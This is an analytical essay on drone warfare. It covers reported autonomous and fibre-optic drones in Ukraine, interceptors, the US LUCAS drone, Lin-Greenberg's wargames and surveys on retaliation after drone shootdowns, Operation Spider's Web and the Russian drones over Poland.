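There is one detailed claim that Ukraine has used fully autonomous drones to kill. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* relays a June 2026 New Scientist report in which the drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy described sending ten quadcopters to the front in a "Terminator mode". They reportedly found and killed Russian soldiers with no human oversight. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) places the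 test near the town of Chasiv Yar in mid-2024 and says it would be the first publicly reported case of its kind if confirmed.

The claim is plausible but weakly supported. A drone maker first made it two years after the reported test, at an event hosted by the Ukrainian embassy. It also conflicts with Bondar's 2025 conclusion that true autonomy was "not yet present on the battlefield", although her interviewees could easily have been unaware of a small secret test. Even if every detail is true, the test involved ten drones in a year when Ukraine built nearly two million.

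Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don't exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer* quotes a programmer with Ukraine's National Guard who said that ordinary practice involved only "task-level autonomy", meaning automatic tracking, assisted navigation and terminal guidance. Tom's Hardware reports that Ukraine forbids fully autonomous targeting of people in the final stage of an attack but has discussed loosening the ban. Ukraine had no formal definition of an autonomous weapon when Bondar wrote, so it may be hard to say what the ban covers.

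Software that suggests targets falls between terminal guidance and full autonomy. *«Знайшов – уразив. Уже без оператора»* ("Found it, hit it. No operator any more"), an October 2026 Radio Svoboda report by Мартищенко, quotes a Ukrainian fighter as saying that the operator may not see the target, but the software detects it a kilometre away and draws a square around it. If the operator then approves the attack, a human is still in the loop, but he or she is relying on the software to have recognised something that is barely visible to the operator, who may be too busy to check.

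That risk grows with the number of drones per operator. Newser's *Ukraine's AI-Driven Drones* mentions a system called Pasika that lets one operator manage dozens of drones. By the fan-out formula, this is possible only if each drone needs very little attention, so the operator can't study every target for long.

### A cable instead of a radio

Armies can avoid jamming by connecting a drone to its operator with a thin glass fibre that unwinds in flight. Jammers have no effect on the signal inside the fibre. The operator keeps a clear picture and can steer the drone or turn it away until the moment of impact, which is more control than terminal guidance leaves. With this option, armies do not always have to choose between losing drones to jamming and giving software more control, so autonomy looks less inevitable.

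Fibre-optic drones appeared in large numbers in August 2024, after Ukraine's incursion into the Russian region of Kursk, according to *Fiber-optic drones have emerged as critical kit for both Russia and Ukraine* (Sutea, 2026). Russia adopted them first, and Ukraine's commander-in-chief admitted in January 2026 that his country was still catching up.

The cable has several costs:

- **Weight:** Ukrainska Pravda reports that the spool weighs more than a kilogram. An FPV drone's explosive charge weighs at most about 1.5 kilograms, so this is a heavy burden. CEPA's *A New and More Deadly Drone on Russia's Battlefields* quotes the analyst Samuel Bendett, who says the drones become larger and slower and therefore easier to shoot down.
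- **Range:** most Ukrainian units fly them 15 to 25 kilometres, and some are working towards 50. This is further than Jajcay's radio-controlled drones usually went, but nowhere near enough for the middle-strike drones.
- **Handling:** the cable can snag on obstacles, and a drone that circles or doubles back may tangle it. Several operators whom Jajcay knew refused to use them for such reasons.
- **Price:** in mid-2025, a drone with 10 kilometres of cable cost about twice as much as a radio-controlled one.

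Both armies have accepted the drawbacks of fibre-optic drones. Ukraine's forces received 374,000 of them through state contracts in 2025, and more than 92 percent of that number again by April 2026, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine has delivered 92% of last year’s fiber-optic drone total to Front* (2026). At that pace they would receive over a million in 2026. A Ukrainian drone operator quoted in Gwara Media's *Russians expand area for using fiber optic drones in Kharkiv Oblast* (2026) says that the cables on Russian drones there have grown from 20 or 30 kilometres to 50 within a year.

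Neither side publishes a full count of its drones by control method. Partial figures include those for Ukraine's National Guard in *20% to 70%* (Vivdych, 2026) and Bondar's estimate of Ukraine's purchasing plans, reported by Breaking Defense (2025).

| Date | Drones counted | Method | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Ukraine's purchases | AI guidance | 0.5% |
| 2025 | Ukraine's purchases (estimated goal) | AI guidance | at least 50% |
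| January 2026 | All drones along the front | Fibre-optic | at most 15% |
| May 2026 | Russian attack drones around Kharkiv | Fibre-optic | 90% |
| September 2026 | Ukraine's National Guard | Fibre-optic | 70%, up from about 20% |

Read alone, the last two rows of the table almost certainly overstate the average use of fibre-optic drones. The Kharkiv figure is one operator's estimate for one area, and the National Guard may be better supplied than other units. Still, the fibre-optic figures are hard to reconcile with the idea that software already makes the decisions because of jamming. For Russia in particular, there is much stronger evidence of cables than of widespread AI guidance.

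It is unclear whether Ukraine met its goal for guidance in 2025, though Axe says FPV drones began to get guidance on a large scale that year. Breaking Defense suggested the plan would multiply Ukraine's killing power twelvefold, which seems far too high. If half the drones hit three or four times as often as before and the total number of drones stays the same, hits rise to 2 to 2.5 times the old level.

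A cable does little to ease a shortage of soldiers, because each drone still needs an operator's full attention. Bondar found that Ukraine wanted autonomy mainly to replace soldiers, since Russia has many more of them. Guidance software also makes a drone easier to fly. CSIS reports that people can learn to use the autonomous features in 30 minutes to a day, whereas the basic pilots' course that Jajcay describes takes about five weeks. So even if jamming were no longer a problem, Ukraine would probably keep moving decisions onto the drone to save labour.

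### Interceptor drones

Cables are also poorly suited to interceptor drones, which chase other drones and ram them or explode nearby. An interceptor has very little time to do this, and it has to follow its target wherever it turns, which is difficult with a trailing cable.

In 2026 Russia made the problem harder by launching more jet-powered drones. *A war of drones* (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026) describes the year as a contest between these drones and Ukraine's interceptors. Russia launched about 2,800 of them in August, eight times as many as in June, according to UNITED24 Media's *Russia Increases Jet-Powered Drone Attacks on Ukraine Eightfold, Launching 2,800 in August*. On 6 December Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Mykhailo Drapatyi, said that his forces were now shooting down 80 percent of them and called the remaining 20 percent "a bloody awful situation" (Fenbert, 2026, *Ukraine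 now shooting down 80% of Russia's jet-powered drones, Drapatyi says*). At August's launch rate, about 560 a month would still get through.

A simple formula shows why speed matters for human approval:

**time to approve = (distance at which the operator recognises the target ÷ closing speed) − video delay**

The following times assume a recognition distance of one kilometre, chosen for illustration, and a delay of two seconds, the lower end of what CSIS reports for FPV drones. The operator has 38 seconds if the interceptor chases a slow propeller drone from behind and gains on it at 25 metres a second, but only three if it meets a jet head-on at a combined 200 metres a second. An interceptor that is slower than a jet can't catch it from behind, so it has to meet the jet head-on, which leaves the operator the least time.

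Three seconds is too short for a person to steer accurately, and probably too short for a considered decision. However, a commander watching a radar screen could approve an attack on a particular incoming drone before the interceptor takes off, and leave the last few seconds to terminal guidance. High closing speed therefore makes automatic steering nearly essential, but it rules out human approval only if the defenders insist on giving it at the last moment, or if too many drones arrive at once.

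Designers are already planning for the second problem. Small Wars Journal (2026) describes a drone maker's plan for an automatic battery of 64 interceptors that needs a human only at the last step, "for now". The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company that makes guidance modules, told CSIS it eventually wants sentry drones that guard a trench and take off by themselves when they detect an attacker.

Automatic interception is easier to justify than automatic attacks on soldiers, because the target usually has no crew either. If the software mistakes one enemy drone for another, nobody dies. It could also attack a crewed aircraft or a friendly drone, and that risk depends on how well the defenders control the airspace. When one side uses uncrewed aircraft, the other has a reason to take human judgment out of its response.

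### How fast designs change

In roughly the time the first CCA took from contract to first flight, Russia began using fibre-optic drones on a large scale, and more than 30 Ukrainian companies started making their own. CSIS reports that an enemy can copy a drone's hardware within weeks, so Ukrainian companies encrypt their software to keep an advantage for longer.

Part of this speed comes from modular design. A Ukrainian team can turn the same basic FPV drone into a bomber, a scout or a radio relay by swapping parts, and can add guidance without designing a new aircraft. Companies also get feedback from the front almost at once. Skydio, an American drone maker, lacked that feedback when it built its X2 drone to US military requirements from the early 2010s, when jamming was rare in the wars America was fighting. The X2 struggled badly in Ukraine in 2022, and the company's staff made more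 than 30 visits to the country over the next two years while developing a replacement.

Moving so fast has also caused problems. Ukrainska Pravda's interviewees complain that quality varies from batch to batch, and that different makers' ground stations don't work with one another's drones. Soldiers used to receive spools and drones separately and glue and solder them together. One officer recalled that many of these drones "crashed for no obvious reason".

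Low price explains the speed better than the absence of a crew does. A maker can lose dozens of $500 drones in testing, but nobody could afford to lose dozens of CCAs. Having no crew makes such experiments tolerable, since a bad design wastes drones rather than killing pilots, but it can't be the main explanation because the CCA has no crew either and will still take years to reach the front line.

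### LUCAS and the spread of the one-way drone

The United States has now copied the idea with LUCAS, the Low-cost Unmanned Combat Attack System, a one-way attack drone that the Arizona company SpektreWorks reverse-engineered from Iran's Shahed-136. *US confirms first combat use of LUCAS one-way attack drone* (Simkins, 2026) puts its cost at about $35,000. SpektreWorks developed it from the FLM 136, a target drone it had built so that American troops could practise against imitation Shaheds. The FLM 136 weighs up to 180 pounds at take-off, carries up to 40 pounds and flies about 500 miles.

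On 3 December 2025 US Central Command, which directs American forces in the Middle East, announced that it had deployed America's first squadron of one-way attack drones, known as LUCAS, to the region (Seapower Magazine, *DRPM-UxS Delivers Over 25,000 Autonomous and C-UAS Systems to CENTCOM AOR*, 2026). On 28 February 2026 the command confirmed that it had used LUCAS in combat for the first time, during strikes on Iran. The operation's targets included command posts, air defences, airfields, and missile and drone launch sites. No public figure seems to exist for how many LUCAS drones hit anything.

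The United States could buy 57 LUCAS drones for the $2 million that Hamilton allowed for one cruise missile. Each drone carries a much smaller warhead, so they are a poor substitute for the missile against a hardened bunker, but they may be good value against a radar or a parked aircraft. Shooting down such drones can also be expensive. Simkins compares a $35,000 Shahed with the $4 million Patriot missile that might shoot it down, a ratio of 114 to 1. The ratio leaves out the value of whatever the Patriot is protecting, which may be far more than $4 million, but a defender can still run out of missiles before the attacker runs out of drones.

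American plans have grown since the strikes. In November 2026 the manufacturer Machina won a $9 million contract to show that its robotic equipment can build LUCAS drones at remote sites (Altman, 2026, *LUCAS Drones To Be Built In Containerized Robotic Micro Factories*). If this works, an army could make expendable drones close to a war instead of shipping them across an ocean. The contract pays for a demonstration, so it is too early to count on drones from these sites.

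Trevithick and Altman (2026) report in *The Army's Plan For Employing LUCAS Kamikaze Drones Against Its Adversaries* that the US Army also wants units that can launch long-range one-way drones at targets such as enemy warships. Human control is harder to maintain in attacks on ships than on airfields, because ships move. A drone flying at an assumed 100 miles an hour needs five hours to cover 500 miles, and in that time a warship steaming at 20 knots could travel 100 nautical miles. Either somebody has to send the drone a new position over a link that the enemy will try to jam, or the drone's software has to search for the ship by itself.

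## Iran's 2019 shootdown of a US drone and the wargames on retaliation

Erik Lin-Greenberg, an MIT political scientist who also commands a US Air Force reserve squadron, expects governments to retaliate less forcefully when another country shoots down one of their drones in peacetime than when it shoots down an aircraft with a crew aboard. He calls this hypothesis remote-controlled restraint. The best-known real case is Iran's shootdown of an American drone in June 2019.

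### A strike called off

Around 4 a.m. on 20 June 2019, an Iranian surface-to-air missile destroyed a US Navy RQ-4A, a maritime version of the Global Hawk, near the Strait of Hormuz. Iran said the drone had violated its airspace, while US Central Command (2019) said it was in international airspace. According to a United States Institute of Peace timeline, an American general said the drone was about 34 kilometres from the Iranian coast, beyond the 22 kilometres that countries can normally claim.

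President Donald Trump called the shootdown "a very big mistake" but soon played it down, guessing that someone "loose and stupid" had fired the missile. "We didn't have a man or woman in the drone," he said. "It would have made a big, big difference."

American forces prepared to attack Iranian radars and missile batteries in response. Trump said he stopped the strike ten minutes beforehand, when a general told him it would kill about 150 people, which he considered "not proportionate to shooting down an unmanned drone". A senior official said planes were already in the air, but Trump later denied this and said he had never given final approval. The War Zone's *Here’s Everything We Know About The U.S. Strikes On Iran* doubted that he first heard a casualty estimate so late.

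Trump responded in other ways, announcing more sanctions and approving a cyberattack on Iranian computers that controlled rocket and missile launches. The cyberattack was only partly a response to the drone's downing. The Pentagon had been preparing it for weeks or months and had proposed it after attacks on two oil tankers, according to *With Trump’s Approval, Pentagon Launched Cyber Strikes Against Iran* (Nakashima, 2019). It targeted the Revolutionary Guard, which American officials blamed for the tanker attacks (Axios, 2019).

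Trump's remarks are good evidence that the lack of a crew mattered, because he made the point before he cancelled the strike as well as afterwards, when he needed to justify the decision. But he had other reasons for restraint. He had campaigned against "endless wars", and Vice President Mike Pence said the administration doubted that Iran's top leaders had authorised the shot. The case also counts partly against the hypothesis because, by Trump's own account, the US was minutes from retaliating for the loss of a drone with air strikes that would have killed 150 people.

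Iran claimed to have drawn the same distinction. A Revolutionary Guard commander said his forces could have shot down a crewed P-8 patrol aircraft with 35 people aboard but chose not to. According to *Iran said it could have shot down a US plane* (Browne and Bozorgmehr, 2019), a US official confirmed that a P-8 was in the area, though in international airspace, and P-8s normally carry nine people. The commander's claim is plausible because the P-8 seems to have been slightly closer to Iran than the drone, though he had an obvious interest in making the attack look restrained.

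Seven years later, Trump reacted very differently to the loss of a crewed aircraft in the same strait. On 8 June 2026 an Iranian drone brought down a US Army Apache helicopter. Rescuers saved its crew, who Trump said "got very lucky" (Noury, 2026, *‘They got very lucky,’ Trump says of downed Apache helicopter’s crew*). The United States attacked Iran the next day (Stewart, Gebeily and Ramadan, 2026, *US launches new strikes on Iran after helicopter downed*). AFP's *US strikes Iran after Apache helicopter downing* relayed reports that the targets included air defences and radars, much like those of the cancelled strike in 2019. However, the two countries were already at war, with a fragile ceasefire, so another strike was a much smaller step than it would have been in 2019.

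### Russia's two losses in 2015

*Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg, 2022) describes two incidents that were closer together. In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had strayed into its airspace, and Russia did not visibly respond. After Turkey shot down a crewed Russian attack jet, Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and a supply convoy in Syria. According to Lin-Greenberg's doctoral dissertation, *Remote Controlled Restraint* (2019), Russia also sent warships with long-range air defences to the Mediterranean, imposed sanctions and moved to halt Russian tourism to Turkey.

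He describes the incidents as "just one month" apart, but the press reports he cites are dated 16 October and 25 November, so the gap was closer to six weeks. The difference hardly affects the argument.

The two losses differed in more than the presence of a pilot. The attack jet was a more valuable weapon, and Russia never admitted that the drone was its own. A government can't easily retaliate for an aircraft it denies having lost. But this denial is part of the effect the hypothesis describes, because a loss is much harder to deny when there is a pilot to bury or bring home. Russia's military retaliation for the jet also hit targets in Syria rather than Turkey, so even a pilot's death led to only limited escalation.

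Governments don't always attack after losing a crew. When North Korea shot down a US reconnaissance plane in 1969 and killed 31 Americans, the United States mobilised a large force but never attacked.

### Seven games with one difference

Real incidents always differ in more than one respect, so Lin-Greenberg designed a wargame in which simulated incidents could differ in only one (*Game of Drones*, 2019). He ran it in autumn 2017 at MIT Lincoln Labs and Harvard with 28 people who had military experience, randomly assigned to seven teams. Each team acted as a planning cell at a US air operations centre and had 30 minutes to recommend a response to a shootdown.

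In the scenario, the invented country of Katunia has a border dispute with Dakastan, an invented American ally. A Katunian missile destroys an unarmed US reconnaissance aircraft in Dakastani airspace, and the wreckage falls in Katunia. Lin-Greenberg varied only the type of aircraft and whether anyone died. He told four teams that the aircraft was a Predator drone, and the other three that it was an MC-12 Liberty, a crewed propeller plane, and that all four people aboard had died.

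| | Drone lost (4 teams) | Crewed aircraft lost (3 teams) |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed military strikes | 0 | 3 |
| Proposed a military recovery operation | 1, "if easy" | 2 |
| Wanted to weaken Katunia's forces | 0 | 3 |
| Wanted to punish Katunia | 0 | 2 |
| Feared unwanted escalation | 4 | 2 |
| Worried about looking weak | 3 | 2 |

All four drone teams chose to respond. One moved later flights away from the border and asked diplomats to condemn the attack. Another planned to go to the United Nations, threaten sanctions and escort future drones with fighters. A third raised the alert level of US forces and sent another reconnaissance flight. The fourth staged a show of force.

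The teams that had lost a crew also tried to limit the damage. One proposed hitting a single missile site from an aircraft in friendly airspace. Another chose to strike military hangars to keep casualties low. The third would attack any forces that got in the way of recovering the bodies.

Lin-Greenberg considers seven games too few for statistics, but a rough calculation shows that chance is an unlikely explanation for the difference between the teams. If three of the seven teams would have proposed strikes whatever they had lost, the probability that random assignment would give the crewed aircraft to exactly those three is 1 in 35, or about 3 percent. It is less clear whether other people would behave the same way in other crises.

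### Calculation and anger

Lin-Greenberg expected two kinds of motive for retaliation. A government with instrumental motives hits back to weaken the attacker, deter another attack or protect its reputation. It tries to match its response to the harm, so a small loss calls for a small response. Emotional motives are a reaction to harm already done. Deaths make people angry, and angry people want to punish the attacker and will accept more risk to do it.

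In the wargames, members of teams that had lost a drone joked about the loss ("Where do you bury the survivors?"), and one concluded, "We are not going to war over a Predator." A colonel whose team had lost a crew said, "The gloves are off."

But most of the discussion was about practical consequences. Worry about looking weak was about equally common in both groups, so it can't explain why only one group proposed strikes. The clearest difference was the wish to weaken Katunia's forces. That wish may not be an independent cause, since people who want a strike for other reasons will probably say it would weaken the enemy. Anger may have mattered more than is apparent from the transcripts. Nobody used words like "vengeance", but Lin-Greenberg thinks training in the law of war may have taught the participants to avoid them.

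The aircraft's price seems to have mattered little. An MC-12 costs $17 million and a Predator just over $4 million, but the teams that lost an MC-12 never mentioned money. The drone Iran shot down in 2019 cost $130 million, more than an F-35A, and Trump still talked about the lack of casualties.

### When the pilot survives

Everyone aboard the MC-12 died in the games, so the results can't separate the effect of losing a crewed aircraft from the effect of losing its crew. Lin-Greenberg therefore added a survey experiment with 158 US military officers. Each officer read about the shootdown of either a drone or a crewed aircraft whose pilot was killed, captured or rescued. The officers then chose one of five responses: no action, a diplomatic protest, economic sanctions, a show of force, or a limited air strike on the missile site. On average, they chose milder responses to the loss of a drone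 than to the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot survived.

The dissertation gives fuller figures from two earlier surveys, one of 78 officers and one of 1,609 members of the American public. The aircraft in the surveys was either a Global Hawk or a crewed U-2 spy plane. The figures for the public below combine versions with a militarily strong adversary and versions with a weak one.

| | Officers: show of force or air strike | Officers: air strike | Public: show of force or air strike | Public: air strike |
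|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone | 37% | 21% | 20% | 8% |
| Crewed, pilot rescued | 53% | 32% | 36% | 16% |
| Crewed, pilot captured | 68% | 26% | 50% | 21% |
| Crewed, pilot killed | 81% | 57% | 47% | 27% |

Public support for a military response is 16 percentage points higher if the downed aircraft had a pilot who was rescued than if it had no crew, and another 11 points higher if the pilot died. More than half of the 27-point difference therefore appears even when nobody dies. Lin-Greenberg suggests that people react to the attacker's willingness to kill and see the pilot's survival as luck.

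The pattern among officers is similar but less certain, because each group had only about 20 people. Just two officers account for the difference in support for air strikes between the drone and rescued-pilot scenarios.

A fifth of the officers would have bombed the missile site in response to the shootdown of a drone, but none of the four drone teams proposed a strike. An officer who favored a strike would usually fail to persuade three teammates who didn't, so the wargames may make individual officers look more restrained than they are.

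### What might change the answer

The teams responded to a written scenario, with no live opponent to exploit their restraint. A real Katunia might have shot down a second Predator, and one drone team had threatened to use force if that happened. Lin-Greenberg accepts that repeated losses could provoke stronger retaliation, especially from a country with few drones.

Iran had shot down about 30 American Reapers during the war by July 2026, according to ABC News' *Iran has shot down 30 US Reaper drones, US official says* (2026). At the last purchase price of about $16 million each, those aircraft were worth $480 million. They made up 5 percent of all the Reapers ever built, and the production line has closed. In September Iran brought down at least two more American drones, according to CBS News' *Iran downed at least 2 unmanned American aircraft in recent days*. The United States had many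 other reasons to strike Iran during the war, so it is very hard to tell whether the thirtieth loss provoked a stronger response than the first.

The players also all worked for an imaginary American commander. In 2019 Lin-Greenberg told Military Times that he had not tried the game with foreign officers, though a retired Chinese officer had talked about drones and crewed aircraft much as Americans do. One conversation is weak evidence that other countries share this view. Russia's silence in October 2015 is better evidence, as is Iran's public silence after Pakistan shot down an Iranian drone in June 2017.

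Military planners don't make the final decision either. Lin-Greenberg thought elected leaders might give more weight to public opinion, which could make them more aggressive after a death. In June 2019 the military had a strike ready after Iran shot down the drone, and President Trump called it off. The games would suggest almost the opposite behavior from planners, although the tanker attacks had already raised tensions.

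### Israel and Iran in February 2018

CSIS's *Unmanned Aerial Systems' Influences on Conflict Escalation Dynamics* opens with what looks like a counterexample: Israel shot down an Iranian drone and then struck 12 targets in Syria. But the fuller account later in the same paper puts the events in a different order:

1. On 10 February 2018 Israel shot down an Iranian drone in Israeli airspace. Israel said the drone was armed.
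2. Israeli fighters struck Iranian targets in Syria, most notably T-4, the air base that had launched the drone.
3. Syria fired missiles at the eight returning jets and brought down an F-16, whose two crew members ejected and survived.
4. Israel attacked 12 Iranian and Syrian targets, including air defences, and claimed to have hit eight.

The largest strike therefore followed the loss of a crewed aircraft. This fits Lin-Greenberg's surveys, in which people wanted a stronger response to the loss of a crewed aircraft even if the pilot survived. His hypothesis also concerns how a drone's owner retaliates after losing it. In this case Iran owned the drone, and Israel was responding to its intrusion.

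The first Israeli strike still fits poorly with the broader claim that drones keep crises small. Israel had already destroyed the drone but sent crewed jets to bomb the base anyway. CSIS explains that losing a drone would not have hurt Iran enough to deter it from sending another. If so, cheap aircraft have a drawback in a crisis, because the less an aircraft is worth to its owner, the more reason an opponent has to attack something else, such as the base it came from or its operators.

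### Easier to send and easier to shoot

Remote-controlled restraint concerns what happens after a drone is lost. Lin-Greenberg also agrees with the older worry that governments will use force more often if their own people are not at risk. In his dissertation's experiments, officers and the public generally preferred drones to crewed aircraft or ground troops. But members of the public would rather send troops on a mission likely to succeed than a drone on one likely to fail.

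American flying hours also support this. CSIS reports that US intelligence and surveillance aircraft flew about nine times as many hours in 2016 as in 2002, while crewed flying hours stayed roughly constant. Drones mostly flew additional missions rather than replacing crewed flights. But the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq created much of the demand, so the availability of drones can't explain all of the growth.

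Drones may also be more likely to draw fire. Lin-Greenberg asked the 78 officers about an armed enemy aircraft that was approaching a coalition base and ignoring radio calls. When it was a drone, 51 percent considered it appropriate to shoot it down, compared with 10 percent when it had a pilot. According to MIT News' *How drones are altering contemporary warfare*, NATO countries in 2025 typically tried to shoot down Russian drones in their airspace, such as those that entered Poland, but intercepted three crewed Russian fighters over Estonia without shooting them down.

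The number of times a government retaliates therefore depends on three things:

**retaliations = flights × chance that the other side shoots the aircraft down × chance that the owner retaliates**

In a rough illustration based on the officers' answers, a drone has a 51 percent chance of being shot down and a 37 percent chance of a military response if it is, which gives a 19 percent chance of a response per flight. For a crewed aircraft, the chances are 10 percent and 81 percent, which gives 8 percent per flight. Counting only air strikes, the figures are 11 percent for drones and 6 percent for crewed aircraft. Drones could therefore increase the total number of retaliatory strikes without any extra flights, even if each shootdown were less likely to lead to one.

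These percentages reflect what the officers considered appropriate, which may differ from what they would do. The two questions also described different situations, since the first was about an armed aircraft near a base and the second about an unarmed one in international airspace. The calculation also assumes that the other side thinks like American officers. But it shows why a milder response to each loss is not enough to make drones stabilising.

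In *The Remote Revolution*, Lin-Greenberg (2025) argues that drones encourage leaders to use military force, but that the resulting confrontations are less likely to grow into wider conflicts. He suggests that the 1960 summit between Eisenhower and Khrushchev would very likely have gone ahead if Francis Gary Powers's U-2 had been a drone.

Lin-Greenberg's book won a 2026 award from the American Political Science Association's foreign policy section, according to MIT Security Studies Program's *The Remote Revolution* (2026). He calls its conclusions "probabilistic rather than deterministic" and warns of moral hazard, meaning that leaders may take more risks because they bear fewer of the consequences. He leaves open what will happen as drones become more autonomous.

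In a reply titled *Bringing Democratic Accountability To Remote Weapons*, Schleusener argues that distance changes what leaders see and what the public feels, and that it will erode democratic accountability for the use of force unless institutions are reformed. Lin-Greenberg's public survey gives some support to this concern. If voters barely react when their country loses a drone, a government can avoid a war it doesn't want, but it can also keep flying risky missions without having to explain them.

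### Skin in the game

Governments also send aircraft to show how much they care about something, and a drone may be less convincing than a crewed aircraft. A threat is easier to believe if making it involves a risk or sacrifice. A government would probably not put a pilot within range of enemy missiles over a trivial matter, but it might send a drone if it had plenty of them.

Lin-Greenberg explored this in another wargame, described in Military Times. Teams had to plan a show of force after a rogue state launched an intercontinental ballistic missile. They could choose between a B-2 bomber and an imaginary uncrewed version with similar capabilities. Some chose the crewed bomber because it showed "skin in the game". Many asked for both, and Lin-Greenberg said the crewed bomber signalled resolve while the uncrewed one signalled capability. Military Times doesn't give the number of teams that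 made each choice, and the game could not show whether an enemy would have understood the difference.

The political scientist Amy Zegart argues, in CSIS's summary, that drones let a government coerce others with less loss of "blood, treasure, and reputation", which makes it easier to carry out its threats. She expects this to work best against countries that can't respond effectively. Against a country with good air defences, sending a crewed aircraft probably still signals more willingness to accept losses.

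A fighter can signal a crewed aircraft to leave by flying close to it, because the pilot will see the fighter and may feel threatened. But a drone's operator is in no danger and may not notice. CSIS concludes that a defender may have few ways to remove a drone short of firing at it, which may partly explain why the officers were so much more willing to shoot one down.

### A wingman beside a crewed jet

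The drones in Lin-Greenberg's wargame were unarmed and flew alone, whereas a CCA would carry missiles and might fly near the fighter whose pilot directs it. Nobody seems to have run the same game with an armed drone flying beside a crewed jet.

The June 2019 shootdown is the closest real parallel, because the P-8 was flying in the same area. Iran could apparently tell the two aircraft apart, and the United States didn't treat the attack on the drone as an attack on the P-8's crew. Both sides would find these distinctions harder to make with a CCA. A Global Hawk and a converted airliner look and fly very differently, but a small jet flying at fighter speed could easily pass for a fighter on radar, and a defender with seconds to act might not know which aircraft had a pilot.

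A pilot, rather than the president, might also make the first decision about retaliation. Trump had hours to consider the loss of the RQ-4. A fighter pilot who sees a missile coming towards the formation can't wait to find out whether it is aimed at the uncrewed wingman, and may fire back in self-defence. That could kill people on the other side before the president learns that the United States has lost only a drone.

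A CCA's weapons would also make restraint harder. They give a defender more reason to shoot, and losing the aircraft would deprive the pilot of missiles needed for protection. The practical case for retaliating is therefore stronger than it was for an old Predator, which one player called "a mostly disposable asset".

Remote-controlled restraint probably still applies to a CCA that flies far ahead of its controller. An enemy could shoot it down as a warning without killing anyone, and the United States could choose not to retaliate. Much of that advantage would disappear if the CCA flew in close formation with its controller. Attacks on drones may encourage air forces to fly them closer to crewed aircraft. After Iran reportedly tried to shoot down a Predator in 2012, the United States began escorting Predators with F-22s, according to Military Times. The escorts made the drones safer but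 put pilots back within range of Iranian missiles.

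## Two cross-border drone operations in 2025

The drone that Iran shot down in 2019 cost $130 million and flew alone. In 2025 much cheaper drones entered two countries in large numbers, where sending crews would have been far riskier. In June Ukraine attacked Russian bomber bases with small drones launched from trucks, in an operation it called Spider's Web. In September at least 19 Russian drones flew into Poland, a member of NATO.

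### Operation Spider's Web

Ukrainian agents spent months smuggling drones into Russia, according to Army Times. On 1 June 2025 the drones took off from parked civilian trucks and struck four nearby bases, including Olenya in the Arctic and Belaya in Siberia. Grosswald's *The Deep Rear Is Dead*, an article on a little-known defence site, reports that the operation used 117 FPV drones, launched 1 to 7 kilometres from their targets. Attacks on two more sites, in the Amur region and near Moscow, seem to have failed.

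Ukraine had no crewed aircraft that could have reached Siberia and returned. The FPV drones couldn't fly far either, so trucks carried them close to their targets. The operation still put people in danger, including the agents and probably the truck drivers, who apparently didn't know what they were carrying.

There seems to be no public figure for the operation's cost. At Jajcay's estimate of $500 in materials per FPV sortie, 117 drones would cost about $58,500. The trucks and months of secret work in Russia almost certainly cost much more.

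Estimates of the damage vary widely. The Security Service of Ukraine's *SSU releases unique footage of special operation ‘Spider Web’* gives the official claim. bne IntelliNews' *Ukraine’s Operation Spiderweb destroyed fewer Russian bombers than claimed* reports an estimate that US officials gave Reuters. The Insider's *Operation Spiderweb* reports what analysts found in satellite images and drone footage. *Russian Strategic Forces Suffer Twin Setbacks* (Liang, 2025) counts only strategic bombers.

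| Source | Aircraft hit | Aircraft destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| Security Service of Ukraine | 41 | "Most" of the 41 |
| US officials | About 20 | 10 or 11 |
| The Insider | Up to 23, from drone footage | 15, from satellite images |
| Liang | Not given | 11 strategic bombers |

The number of aircraft destroyed is probably between 10 and 15. Satellite images can't rule out 41 hits because they can miss lighter damage, but Ukraine had good reason to publish footage of the other hits if it had any. Some of the aircraft lost were not bombers. At Olenya, Janes identified four destroyed Tu-95MS bombers and a transport plane.

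Ukraine valued the damage at $7 billion, or about $170 million for each of the 41 aircraft. At that average, 11 destroyed aircraft would be worth $1.9 billion. Even if the operation had cost $10 million, Ukraine would have destroyed about $190 worth of aircraft for every dollar spent. The dollar figures also understate the loss, because Russia no longer builds the Tu-95.

### What the software may have done

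According to Grosswald, the drones' software could recognise the outlines of Tu-95MS and Tu-22M3 bombers. Operators sent commands over mobile phone networks, and the drones had autonomous modes to reduce the effect of the network delay.

It is unclear what a drone did if its link failed. If an operator had already locked the drone onto a bomber, it could have continued by ordinary terminal guidance. If the drone could pick a bomber from the row by itself, it would have met the US definition of an autonomous weapon system, even though people had chosen the base and the type of aircraft. A parked bomber would be an unusually easy target for such software because it is large, has a distinctive shape and doesn't move.

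The results give little reason to think the software made the drones unusually accurate. If 117 drones hit about 20 aircraft, the hit rate was 17 percent, which is within Bondar's range for drones without guidance and far below her range for drones with it. Ukraine's own figure of 41 aircraft would make the rate 35 percent. This is only a rough check, because several drones may have hit the same bomber and others may never have left their trucks.

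### Nuclear-capable bombers and Russia's reply

Russia uses these bombers to fire conventional missiles at Ukraine, but they can also carry nuclear weapons. An attack that Ukraine intended to stop the air raids could therefore look to Russia like an attack on its nuclear forces. Russia's published doctrine allows nuclear use if an attack on critical military sites would disrupt its nuclear forces' ability to respond. Spider's Web fell well short of that threshold, since most of Russia's long-range warheads are on land-based and submarine-launched missiles. The worry was that Russia's leaders might judge it differently, or fear that more attacks would follow.

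The German Marshall Fund's *Caught in the Spider's Web* notes that the attack came on the eve of ceasefire talks in Istanbul. The talks still went ahead. President Trump said on 4 June that Vladimir Putin had told him Russia would have to respond. Two days later Russia launched a large missile and drone attack on Kyiv and other cities, which its defence ministry called a response to Ukrainian "terrorist acts".

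Those statements are evidence that Russia meant the attack partly as retaliation, but they don't show that Spider's Web caused it. Russia had been bombing Ukrainian cities for more than three years, and it also blamed Ukraine for deadly railway bridge explosions that happened the day before Spider's Web. It would probably have launched another large attack that month anyway. At most, Spider's Web may have affected the attack's timing or size.

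### The drones over Poland

The first drones crossed into Poland at about 11:30 p.m. on 9 September 2025, during a Russian air raid on Ukraine, and the last reported crossing was at 6:30 the next morning (The War Zone, 2025). Graef and Oliker (2025), in *A Three-Body Problem*, count at least 19. Most seem to have been Gerberas, cheap drones that Russia often uses as decoys, and none turned out to be armed.

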